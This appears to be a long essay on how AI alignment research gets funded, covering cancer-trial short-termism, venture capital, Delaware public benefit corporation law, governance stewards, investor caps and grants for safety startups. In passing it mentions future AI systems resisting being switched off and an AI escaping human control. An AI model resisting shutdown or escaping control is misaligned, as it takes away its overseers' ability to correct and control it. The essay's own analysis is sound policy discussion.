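Budish and colleagues then matched the trials in a cancer registry between 1973 and 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

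| Patients in the trial | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | 6,083 |
| Abnormal cells that have not invaded other tissue | 152 |
| People without cancer, to prevent it | 523 |

About 10% of patients whose cancer has reached distant organs live five more years, compared with about 70% of those whose cancer has not spread. Yet there were about twice as many trials for patients in the first group. A rough adjustment for the number of patients and the years of life they lose hardly changed the pattern.

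Trial length might not be why companies invest less in early cancers. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients close to death might be more eager for new drugs. Leukemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymph system, helped to test these explanations because regulators routinely accept a surrogate endpoint for them, an early measurement that predicts survival. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) gives the example of a patient's white blood cell count. Trials of these drugs need not last longer when patients live longer, and among these cancers the bias against patients with better prospects disappeared. Survival improved for both mild and deadly forms, whereas for other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest. IFP, an American policy institute, reports from the study that blood cancers attracted 112%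 more private R&D than solid tumours, and that each year cut from the wait raised R&D by 7 to 23%.

Budish and colleagues also found that both public and private funders supported slow trials less often than fast ones, though the bias was significantly stronger among private funders. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. A startup that relies on grants may still face pressure for quick results, since public funders also favored faster trials.

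They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life to the delays, worth $89B at $100,000 a year. This is their least certain number. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, shows that it comes from the gap in survival gains between blood cancers and other cancers, about 1.07 years per patient. If blood cancers are simply easier to treat, the estimate is too high.

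The study's main weakness is that either impatience or the patent system could produce the same pattern. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a drug, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of sales under patent. Suppose a drug would earn $100M a year until its patent ran out, and the company filed the patent on the day the trial began and wants a 10% yearly return (the sales and rate of return are invented). A 3-year trial would leave 17 years of sales, worth about $603M on the day of filing. An 18-year trial would leave two years of sales, worth about $31M. If the law guaranteed the slower drug 17 years of sales as well, its value would rise to about $144M. The remaining gap comes from the longer wait for sales, and no change to patents would remove it. The study provides no way to tell how much of the real gap comes from each cause.

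Patents matter less for alignment because few alignment results are patented, but impatience matters just as much. The wait may be much shorter than 18 years, though. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a theory of corrigibility would face roughly the same delay as the fast prostate trial. The bigger problem is that the theory may never lead to a sale.

### What venture capital funds

Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda are economists who study venture capital. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, reviewed what researchers know about how it shapes new technology. They were concerned that:

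- only a very narrow band of technologies fits what institutional venture investors need;
- a fairly small number of investors decides where much of the money for radical new technology goes;
- venture firms have relaxed the close attention they used to pay to how companies are governed.

This review makes no new measurement, so it has no single effect to compare with Bernstein's 40%. Its chief weakness is that the ability to judge whether venture capital benefits society is, in Lerner and Nanda's word, "nascent". They can describe what investors pick, but they have much more trouble showing what society lost because investors passed over something else.

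The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) calls ventures "tough tech" if they build on new science and don't yet have a well-defined market. WIPO (2020) reports that governments have helped similar startups by paying for early experiments and by being a customer. In alignment, AISI's grants are an example of the first, and the Pentagon's interest in gradient routing could become a small example of the second.

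The narrow band helps explain why investors have backed Goodfire's interpretability tools while nobody has built a venture-backed company around corrigibility. The small number of investors also weakens the common argument that startups escape the handful of grantmakers who decide what gets funded, since founders may end up depending on another small group.

Weaker governance could help or hurt research that no customer pays for. An investor who doesn't interfere will not close an alignment team, but also will not object if the founder closes it. Conjecture's founders held most of the votes and changed the research themselves.

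### From listed companies to startups

Bernstein studied companies that were ready to go public, and Arora and colleagues studied companies that already had. Most AI safety companies are far from going public, so neither result applies directly to them.

Many of the large companies that cut back on science could have kept paying for it with profits from other products. A startup has less of this protection, and Conjecture had no such income. But a company that mainly sells photocopiers can close its laboratory and continue its main business, while a company founded to do research may be slower to drop it, because its staff joined to do research and its investors may have bought shares for the same reason.

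The stock market has also changed since the period Bernstein studied. In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa point to a 1996 US law that made it easier for startups to raise money privately. Startups can now grow to a size that few private firms used to reach, so fewer go public, and those that do are older. Ewens and Farre-Mensa think founders are using their stronger bargaining position to stay private longer.

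Safe Superintelligence has raised billions without going public, which would have been very hard in the 1980s. Staying private can delay the pressures that Bernstein found after an IPO, but private investors can also be impatient, as the report about Sutskever's backers suggests. Bernstein's study therefore applies best to Anthropic, though still with caution, because few of the companies he studied can have had founders with a majority of the votes, and nobody has studied a listing as large as Anthropic's.

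The cancer study applies best to AI safety startups. Its trial data include small companies as well as large ones, and Cougar was small. The venture capitalists Budish and colleagues interviewed also said the fixed patent term had an important effect on research investments. Venture funds must return money in about ten years, so they should dislike an 18-year trial at least as much as a large drug company does.

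### Why biotechnology investors were willing to wait

Arora and colleagues found companies withdrawing from science in almost every industry they examined, "except perhaps biotechnology". Biotechnology is also the clearest case of investors funding years of research before any revenue. Cougar, for example, had no product on the market when it tested abiraterone, the prostate cancer drug in the 3-year trial. The drug gave patients about 3.9 more months of life. Johnson & Johnson bought Cougar in 2009 for about $1 billion, two years before regulators approved the drug.

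Three conditions made it reasonable for investors to wait. One was patent protection. A drug is a specific molecule, so a rival that sells the same molecule is easy to catch.

Another was that companies test drugs in stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug has to pass three trials, which cost $5M, $25M and $100M, and that its chances of passing are 40%, 40% and 60%. It has a 9.6% chance of passing all three. If investors had to commit the whole $130M at the start, a successful drug would have to be worth about $1.35B for them to break even on average. But they can stop after any failure, so they pay for the second trial only 40% of the time and the third only 16% of the time. That lowers their average cost to $31M, and they break even if a successful drug is worth about $323M. Each trial the drug passes also gives new investors a reason to pay more for shares, so the company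 can raise more money before it sells any drugs.

The third was a buyer for the startup or its drug. Large drug companies have sales forces and factories and need new products as their old patents run out, so a startup's investors can be paid before any patient has bought the drug.

Even so, Cougar's investors did not pay for the basic science. Chemists at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, which relies heavily on charity and public money, had discovered abiraterone in the 1990s, and the investors paid to find out whether it worked in patients. Such testing is expensive and slow, but it is closer to Apollo's work on Watcher than to a theory of why future AI systems might resist being switched off.

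### Which of these conditions AI safety research has

Patents mostly don't protect AI safety research. A training method leaves little trace in the finished model, so its inventor would struggle to prove that a rival had used it. Secrecy is the main protection left, and Goodfire mostly gives it up by publishing.

AI safety researchers can try a method cheaply on a small model, as AE Studio did with self-other overlap, and move to a larger one if it works. But the field has no agreed final trial. Investors in a cancer drug know in advance which result would persuade a regulator. Nobody has set a comparable standard for showing that an AI system will stay honest when it is more capable than the people checking it.

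Tests on today's models could serve as surrogate endpoints, and Hobbhahn more or less assumes this when arguing for safety products. But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome people care about. Doctors can check a blood measurement against how long patients lived, but alignment researchers have no such record for systems that do not exist yet. Apollo has itself argued that tests of one generation of models cannot reveal what the next will do. If a poor surrogate became the accepted test, investors would fund methods that pass it, whether or not those methods worked.

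AI safety has recently gained some large buyers. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is the best evidence that a venture fund could make its money back on interpretability. But there are far fewer of these buyers than there are drug companies. They want researchers and tools that improve their own models, and none has offered to buy a result in corrigibility.

Drug companies pay for trials of safety and effectiveness largely because they may not sell a drug without them. A law requiring AI developers to prove certain things before releasing a model would give them a similar reason to pay for the proof. The law would have to specify what counts as proof, and nobody yet knows how to do that for the most capable systems.

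## Charters, sympathetic investors and grants as protection for unpaid research

No law yet requires anyone to fund alignment research that has no customer, so founders who want to keep doing it have to make their own arrangements. Many start with the company's legal form. Elicit, Goodfire, Apollo and Anthropic are all public benefit corporations (PBCs).

### What Delaware law requires

Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, which has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects.

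The directors have wide discretion. They meet this duty if a decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. If an alignment company were a year from running out of money and its directors, after studying the accounts, moved all its alignment researchers to the product, a court would probably let the decision stand, because many sensible people would approve of it.

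Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Users, outside researchers and the general public can't sue, because directors owe no duty to people merely because they would gain from the public benefit. At a private company worth $1.25B, as Goodfire was in February 2026, 2% is a $25M stake. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2M worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic listed at about $1.5T, so its shareholders have since needed only about a millionth of the company to sue. A charter is therefore easier to enforce at a huge listed company than at a small private one, where the research is usually in more danger.

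A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and how well it thinks it has done. The report could show things that a staff page can't, such as how many people at Apollo do work that nobody buys. But unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to share the report with anyone else or have an outsider check it.

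Shareholders can end a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) by amending its charter. In Delaware, this used to take two thirds of the outstanding shares. Micheletti (2020), in *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, described a proposal to lower the threshold to a simple majority, and the National Law Review reports that the change was made. Founders with 60% of the votes can now end the status without the support of investors who hold the other 40%. If later rounds leave the investors with 55%, they can outvote the founders, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's xAI, formed as a Nevada PBC in 2023, dropped the status in May 2024. Few people noticed until the following year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

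### The first court ruling

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The company needed money, and an independent committee of its board negotiated a loan from two existing investors. The loan could convert into shares, which would raise the investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not properly checked whether anyone else would offer more.

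Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders once they decide to sell control. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court dismissed the claims before it. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a different duty, because they must balance price against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. An alignment company organized as a PBC could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer who promises to keep the researchers.

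The ruling protects directors who want to do this but doesn't require it. The plaintiffs complained about price, so the court did not have to decide what happens when directors neglect the public benefit. The generous standard that protected MPower's committee would presumably protect such directors too.

Investors don't seem to mind the PBC form. The person from Fulcrum Research who reported that no seed investor had cared about it believed the same was true of Theorem Labs, another safety startup. That is only two companies, but PBCs are no longer unusual. Weil, a law firm, counts nearly two dozen that trade on stock exchanges or plan to. Investors are probably indifferent because they don't expect the form to stop them from doing anything. That makes it easy for a founder to adopt, but a weak safeguard for research.

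### Why stronger safeguards can fail

Besides choosing a legal form, OpenAI and Anthropic changed who controls the company, and OpenAI also limited what its investors could earn. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026), Weiss doubts that other AI startups should copy them, though he argues from theory and the customs of startup finance because he thinks two companies are too few to generalise from.

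Founders and investors normally share control of a startup, but they can give some of it to outsiders with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls "Alignment Stewards". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one example, and the director in Apollo's mission seat has a similar role. Weiss argues that votes often matter less than supplying something the company can't do without. Investors pay in stages, so they can withhold the next payment. Large technology firms also provide computing power, and a founder whom everyone considers irreplaceable can threaten to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and almost all the staff threatened to quit. The board reinstated him five days after the dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

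Weiss uses a simple calculation to show that even a perfect steward would sometimes give way. Suppose a product would do society 5 units of net good, or 15 with an extra safety feature, and the company's only investor will let it close unless it releases the product at once. A steward who cares only about society releases it without the feature, because 5 units are better than none. Society loses the other 10 units even though nobody on the board acted in bad faith. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the steward lets the company close, and society loses the 5 units of good.

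Investors may refuse to join the next funding round unless the company moves five alignment researchers to its product. A mission director devoted to alignment may have to agree, because if the company closes, it will employ no researchers. Such a director can stop colleagues from dropping the research out of indifference, but can do much less about a shortage of money.

Weiss also doubts that stewards will always make better decisions than founders. They are less likely to put profit before safety, but more likely to make honest mistakes, because founders know the technology better than any part-time director can. He thinks the balance between these risks depends on the product. Judging whether an AI system that controls nuclear missiles might escape human control takes a lot of technical skill, though the harm if it did is obvious. The cultural effects of a program that chooses music are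 hard to understand, even though the program itself is simple.

Whether an alignment project deserves another two years is mostly a technical judgment. An independent director who wanted to stop Conjecture's founders from giving up interpretability in 2022 would have had to tell them they had misjudged their own research. The later interest in sparse autoencoders suggests the director might have been right, but few outsiders could have known this then.

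### Limiting what investors can earn

OpenAI also tried capping investors' profits. Its earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. An investor who can't earn more has less reason to object when the company puts safety first. OpenAI has since removed the caps.

Caps on returns have little effect on investors who profit in other ways. Weiss cites figures showing that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A cap on Nvidia's return from Safe Superintelligence would make little difference if Nvidia expects to earn its money back by selling processors to the company.

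A cap can also lead an investor to oppose safety measures. In Weiss's example, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100M, and each can veto a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120M, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90M.

| Cap on one shareholder's payout | Payout if the feature fails | Payout if it succeeds | Average change from $50M, or from the cap if lower |
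|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | $5M | $5M | None |
| $50M | $45M | $50M | Loss of $2.5M |
| $500M | $45M | $60M | Gain of $2.5M |

With the $500M cap, the shareholder has the same incentives as one with no cap and supports the feature. With the $50M cap, he can only lose, so he vetoes it unless he cares enough about safety to accept the loss.

The $5M cap seems to protect unpaid research best, because a shareholder with that cap loses nothing when the company spends more on the research, as long as the company stays valuable enough to pay him the full $5M. But a venture fund could hardly accept such a cap. The fund in the earlier example put $4M into each company and needed a single success to return $100M, or 25 times its investment. A cap of 10 times the investment would limit the fund to $40M, while a cap of 100 times would allow $400M and almost never apply.

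Weiss concludes that these structures work only in narrow circumstances, and that an ordinary startup that adopts them gets worse terms from investors and has more trouble hiring. Founders whom investors are desperate to back can avoid much of this. He also thinks the public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds little, because directors of ordinary companies can already justify safety as good for business in the long run, courts seldom second-guess them, and venture investors rarely sue founders.

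Weiss's most useful point for a founder is that Delaware lets a company write almost any rule about its governance into its charter. A recent amendment also lets a company sign a contract with a shareholder that requires a given person's or body's consent before the company takes specified actions. An alignment company might use these powers to let an outside body veto any cut that takes its research budget below, say, $2M a year, which would be far more precise than a duty to balance interests. Other shareholders might challenge the veto, and Weiss found no case law on how the amendment applies to such arrangements. The veto also couldn't fund the research if the company ran short of money.

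### Investors who choose safety companies

Some funds and accelerators invest specifically in AI safety and security. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) to back companies that make AI safer to use. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund offers each company $100,000, plus mentoring and help with applying to Y Combinator. It invests through a SAFE, a contract that turns into shares when the startup next sells some. The contract values the company at no more than $10M, so $100,000 buys about 1% before later investors dilute it.

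Ralston is open about his aims in *How profits can drive AI safety*, writing that investors who back safety startups "are chasing returns" and that if they also help AI to spread more widely, that is a side effect. He doesn't give a target return, but the terms imply large companies. Suppose a fund makes 20 such investments of $100,000 each, takes 1% of each company and wants three times its money. The companies would have to sell for $600M in total, yet each investment would pay one researcher earning $250,000 a year for less than five months.

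Ralston's examples are all companies with customers. Lucid Computing proves to organisations where in the world their AI is running, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from attacks. He accepts that profit alone probably won't deal with some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten humanity's existence. He thinks these need public money and sustained research. So even an investor who set up a fund for AI safety expects someone else to pay for research that no customer buys.

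Juniper Ventures, one of Apollo's backers, launched its first fund in 2024 and invests only in what it calls AI assurance. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has committed $2.5M to Juniper's second fund. Juniper also mentors founders through the MATS training programme. According to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, it looks for founders with deep knowledge of a field, urgency, and an idea that seems "incredibly obvious" but that nobody has built. Its list of subjects includes interpretability and evaluations, and it mentions Goodfire by name, so it is open to work like Goodfire's. But a theory of corrigibility would not seem obvious enough to qualify.

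Fifty Years (50Y) led the seed rounds of both Elicit and Apollo, which makes it the closest these cases come to a repeat investor in alignment. The two companies have kept more of their original purpose than most. But before 50Y invested, both had done years of donor-funded work and had a product in mind or already in use. Any seed investor's influence also fades, because a later round of $50M or $150M usually needs a much larger fund to lead it, and by Weiss's reasoning that fund will have more influence than the sympathetic investors who came first.

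### How an accelerator's rules changed Luthien

In early 2026 Luthien, a young non-profit, joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, an accelerator for safety startups that required its members to be for-profit. Luthien (2026) announced that it was becoming a PBC and gave this rule as a reason. It also complained that "grant cycles move slower than the market we're trying to shape", that the US tax authorities had still not decided whether donations to it were tax-deductible, and that companies were adopting coding agents so fast that it had to release products soon.

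A team in such a hurry to sell products might well have become a company anyway. But the accelerator made becoming one a condition of joining a four-month programme, though the choice concerned the team's next ten years. Slow grantmakers had also helped to push Luthien in that direction.

Luthien agreed with each donor separately on what to do with its existing grants. It had no intellectual property to buy from its non-profit, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the new company when they incorporated it. Elicit and Apollo had to pay for what donors had funded.

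Its charter would let an outside "Mission Guardian" body elect one director, much as Anthropic's trust elects directors. The founders have put off filling the seat and set no deadline. For now, the protection depends on the founders, who have signed pledges to the mission and hold shares with seven votes each, which give them a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This would help them resist impatient investors, but it would not protect the mission if the founders changed their minds, as Conjecture's founders did.

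### Keeping research outside the product budget

A sister non-profit can hold money that the company's shareholders have no claim to. State attorneys general oversee non-profits, although Weiss cites legal scholars who think enforcement is often weak. Nobody in government has that job for a PBC's public purpose. Outside funders can pay for alignment research through AE Studio's foundation without paying for consulting. Apollo's old non-profit will continue with field-building, according to Luthien's summary of the plan.

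A sister non-profit protects research only if it keeps some researchers on its payroll or can pay others to do the work. Ought still exists, but most of its staff went to Elicit, so it has nobody to carry on its experiments. A non-profit can also be useful as a shareholder. Ought received shares in Elicit, and if its holding is at least 2%, it could sue Elicit's directors for ignoring the company's public benefit. It would have little chance of winning, but no other outsider with an interest in the original research question could sue at all.

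Funders can also give a restricted grant directly to the company for a specific piece of work. Apollo relies on philanthropy for some of its governance work and research, and AE Studio took a grant for research on self-other overlap. The researchers can stay close to the company's engineers and customers, and the funder can stop paying if the work changes.

A restricted grant doesn't always lead to more research. Suppose a company spends $1M a year of its own money on alignment and wins a $1M grant for the same purpose. It can now move its own $1M to the product. Its accounts would show that it had spent the whole grant on alignment, but the amount of alignment research would be the same as before. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring the company to keep up its own spending, or by paying only for work the company would clearly never fund itself. The second condition is easier to meet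 the further the research is from any product.

Small philanthropic grants are about the same size as SAIF's investments. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund typically gives new projects between $10,000 and $150,000, and rarely more than $300,000. For a team that isn't sure it has a product, a $100,000 grant is better than an investment of the same size because the team doesn't have to sell shares or promise growth.

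Marius Hobbhahn's proposal was meant for teams in this position. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would then become either equity or a donation. If the researchers found a product that customers wanted and that also reduced extreme risks, they would start a PBC and the funder would own part of it. Otherwise they would start a non-profit. He thought a few programmes already came close to this, including 50Y's 5050 and Seldon Lab. But the rule Luthien encountered at Seldon Lab required teams to settle whether they would be for-profit or non-profit, which his proposal would leave open during the six months.

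Suppose a funder supports ten teams of four researchers in this way. At $250,000 per researcher per year, six months of support costs $500,000 per team, or $5M in all. Three teams start companies, and the funder's money converts into a 5% stake in each. Ignoring dilution, the three companies must be worth a combined $100M for the funder to get its $5M back. A philanthropic funder could accept less, since it would otherwise have given the whole sum away. An investor would find a loss harder to accept, and would be tempted to encourage teams to conclude that they have a product.

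This seems the most promising of the three arrangements for avoiding a bad start, and it would have suited Luthien. But it would not support research after the six months ended. The seven teams without a product would still have to find grants to continue, perhaps for many years.

### When somebody buys the company

A buyer who acquires all the shares can rewrite the charter, replace the directors and close the research team. The MPower ruling helps only before the sale, by letting directors consider more than the price. If Goodfire's board had decided to sell, it could have weighed OpenAI's offer of more than $5B against a lower offer from a buyer that would let the researchers keep publishing. After the sale, only promises in the sale contract would protect the researchers.

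A large firm can also take on a startup's staff without buying the company. In what Weiss calls a "reverse acquihire", the firm hires the startup's employees and pays to license its technology, and the startup uses the fees to repay its investors. Amazon reportedly made such a deal with Adept AI, Google with Character.AI, and Microsoft with Inflection. None of the three began as a safety research company, but an alignment laboratory would be an easy target, because most of its value lies in what its researchers know. The laboratory might keep its charter and its mission director while the research moved to the new employer. PBC directors would have to weigh the public benefit when they approved the licence, but they couldn't stop their researchers from resigning.

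Ought's sale to Elicit is a better guide to what happens to alignment research in a sale. Conditions were unusually favorable, since the board that approved it had no shareholders to satisfy and the buyer was a new company run by Ought's own staff. Even so, few new experiments on factored cognition followed. A buyer less attached to the research would probably have continued less of it.
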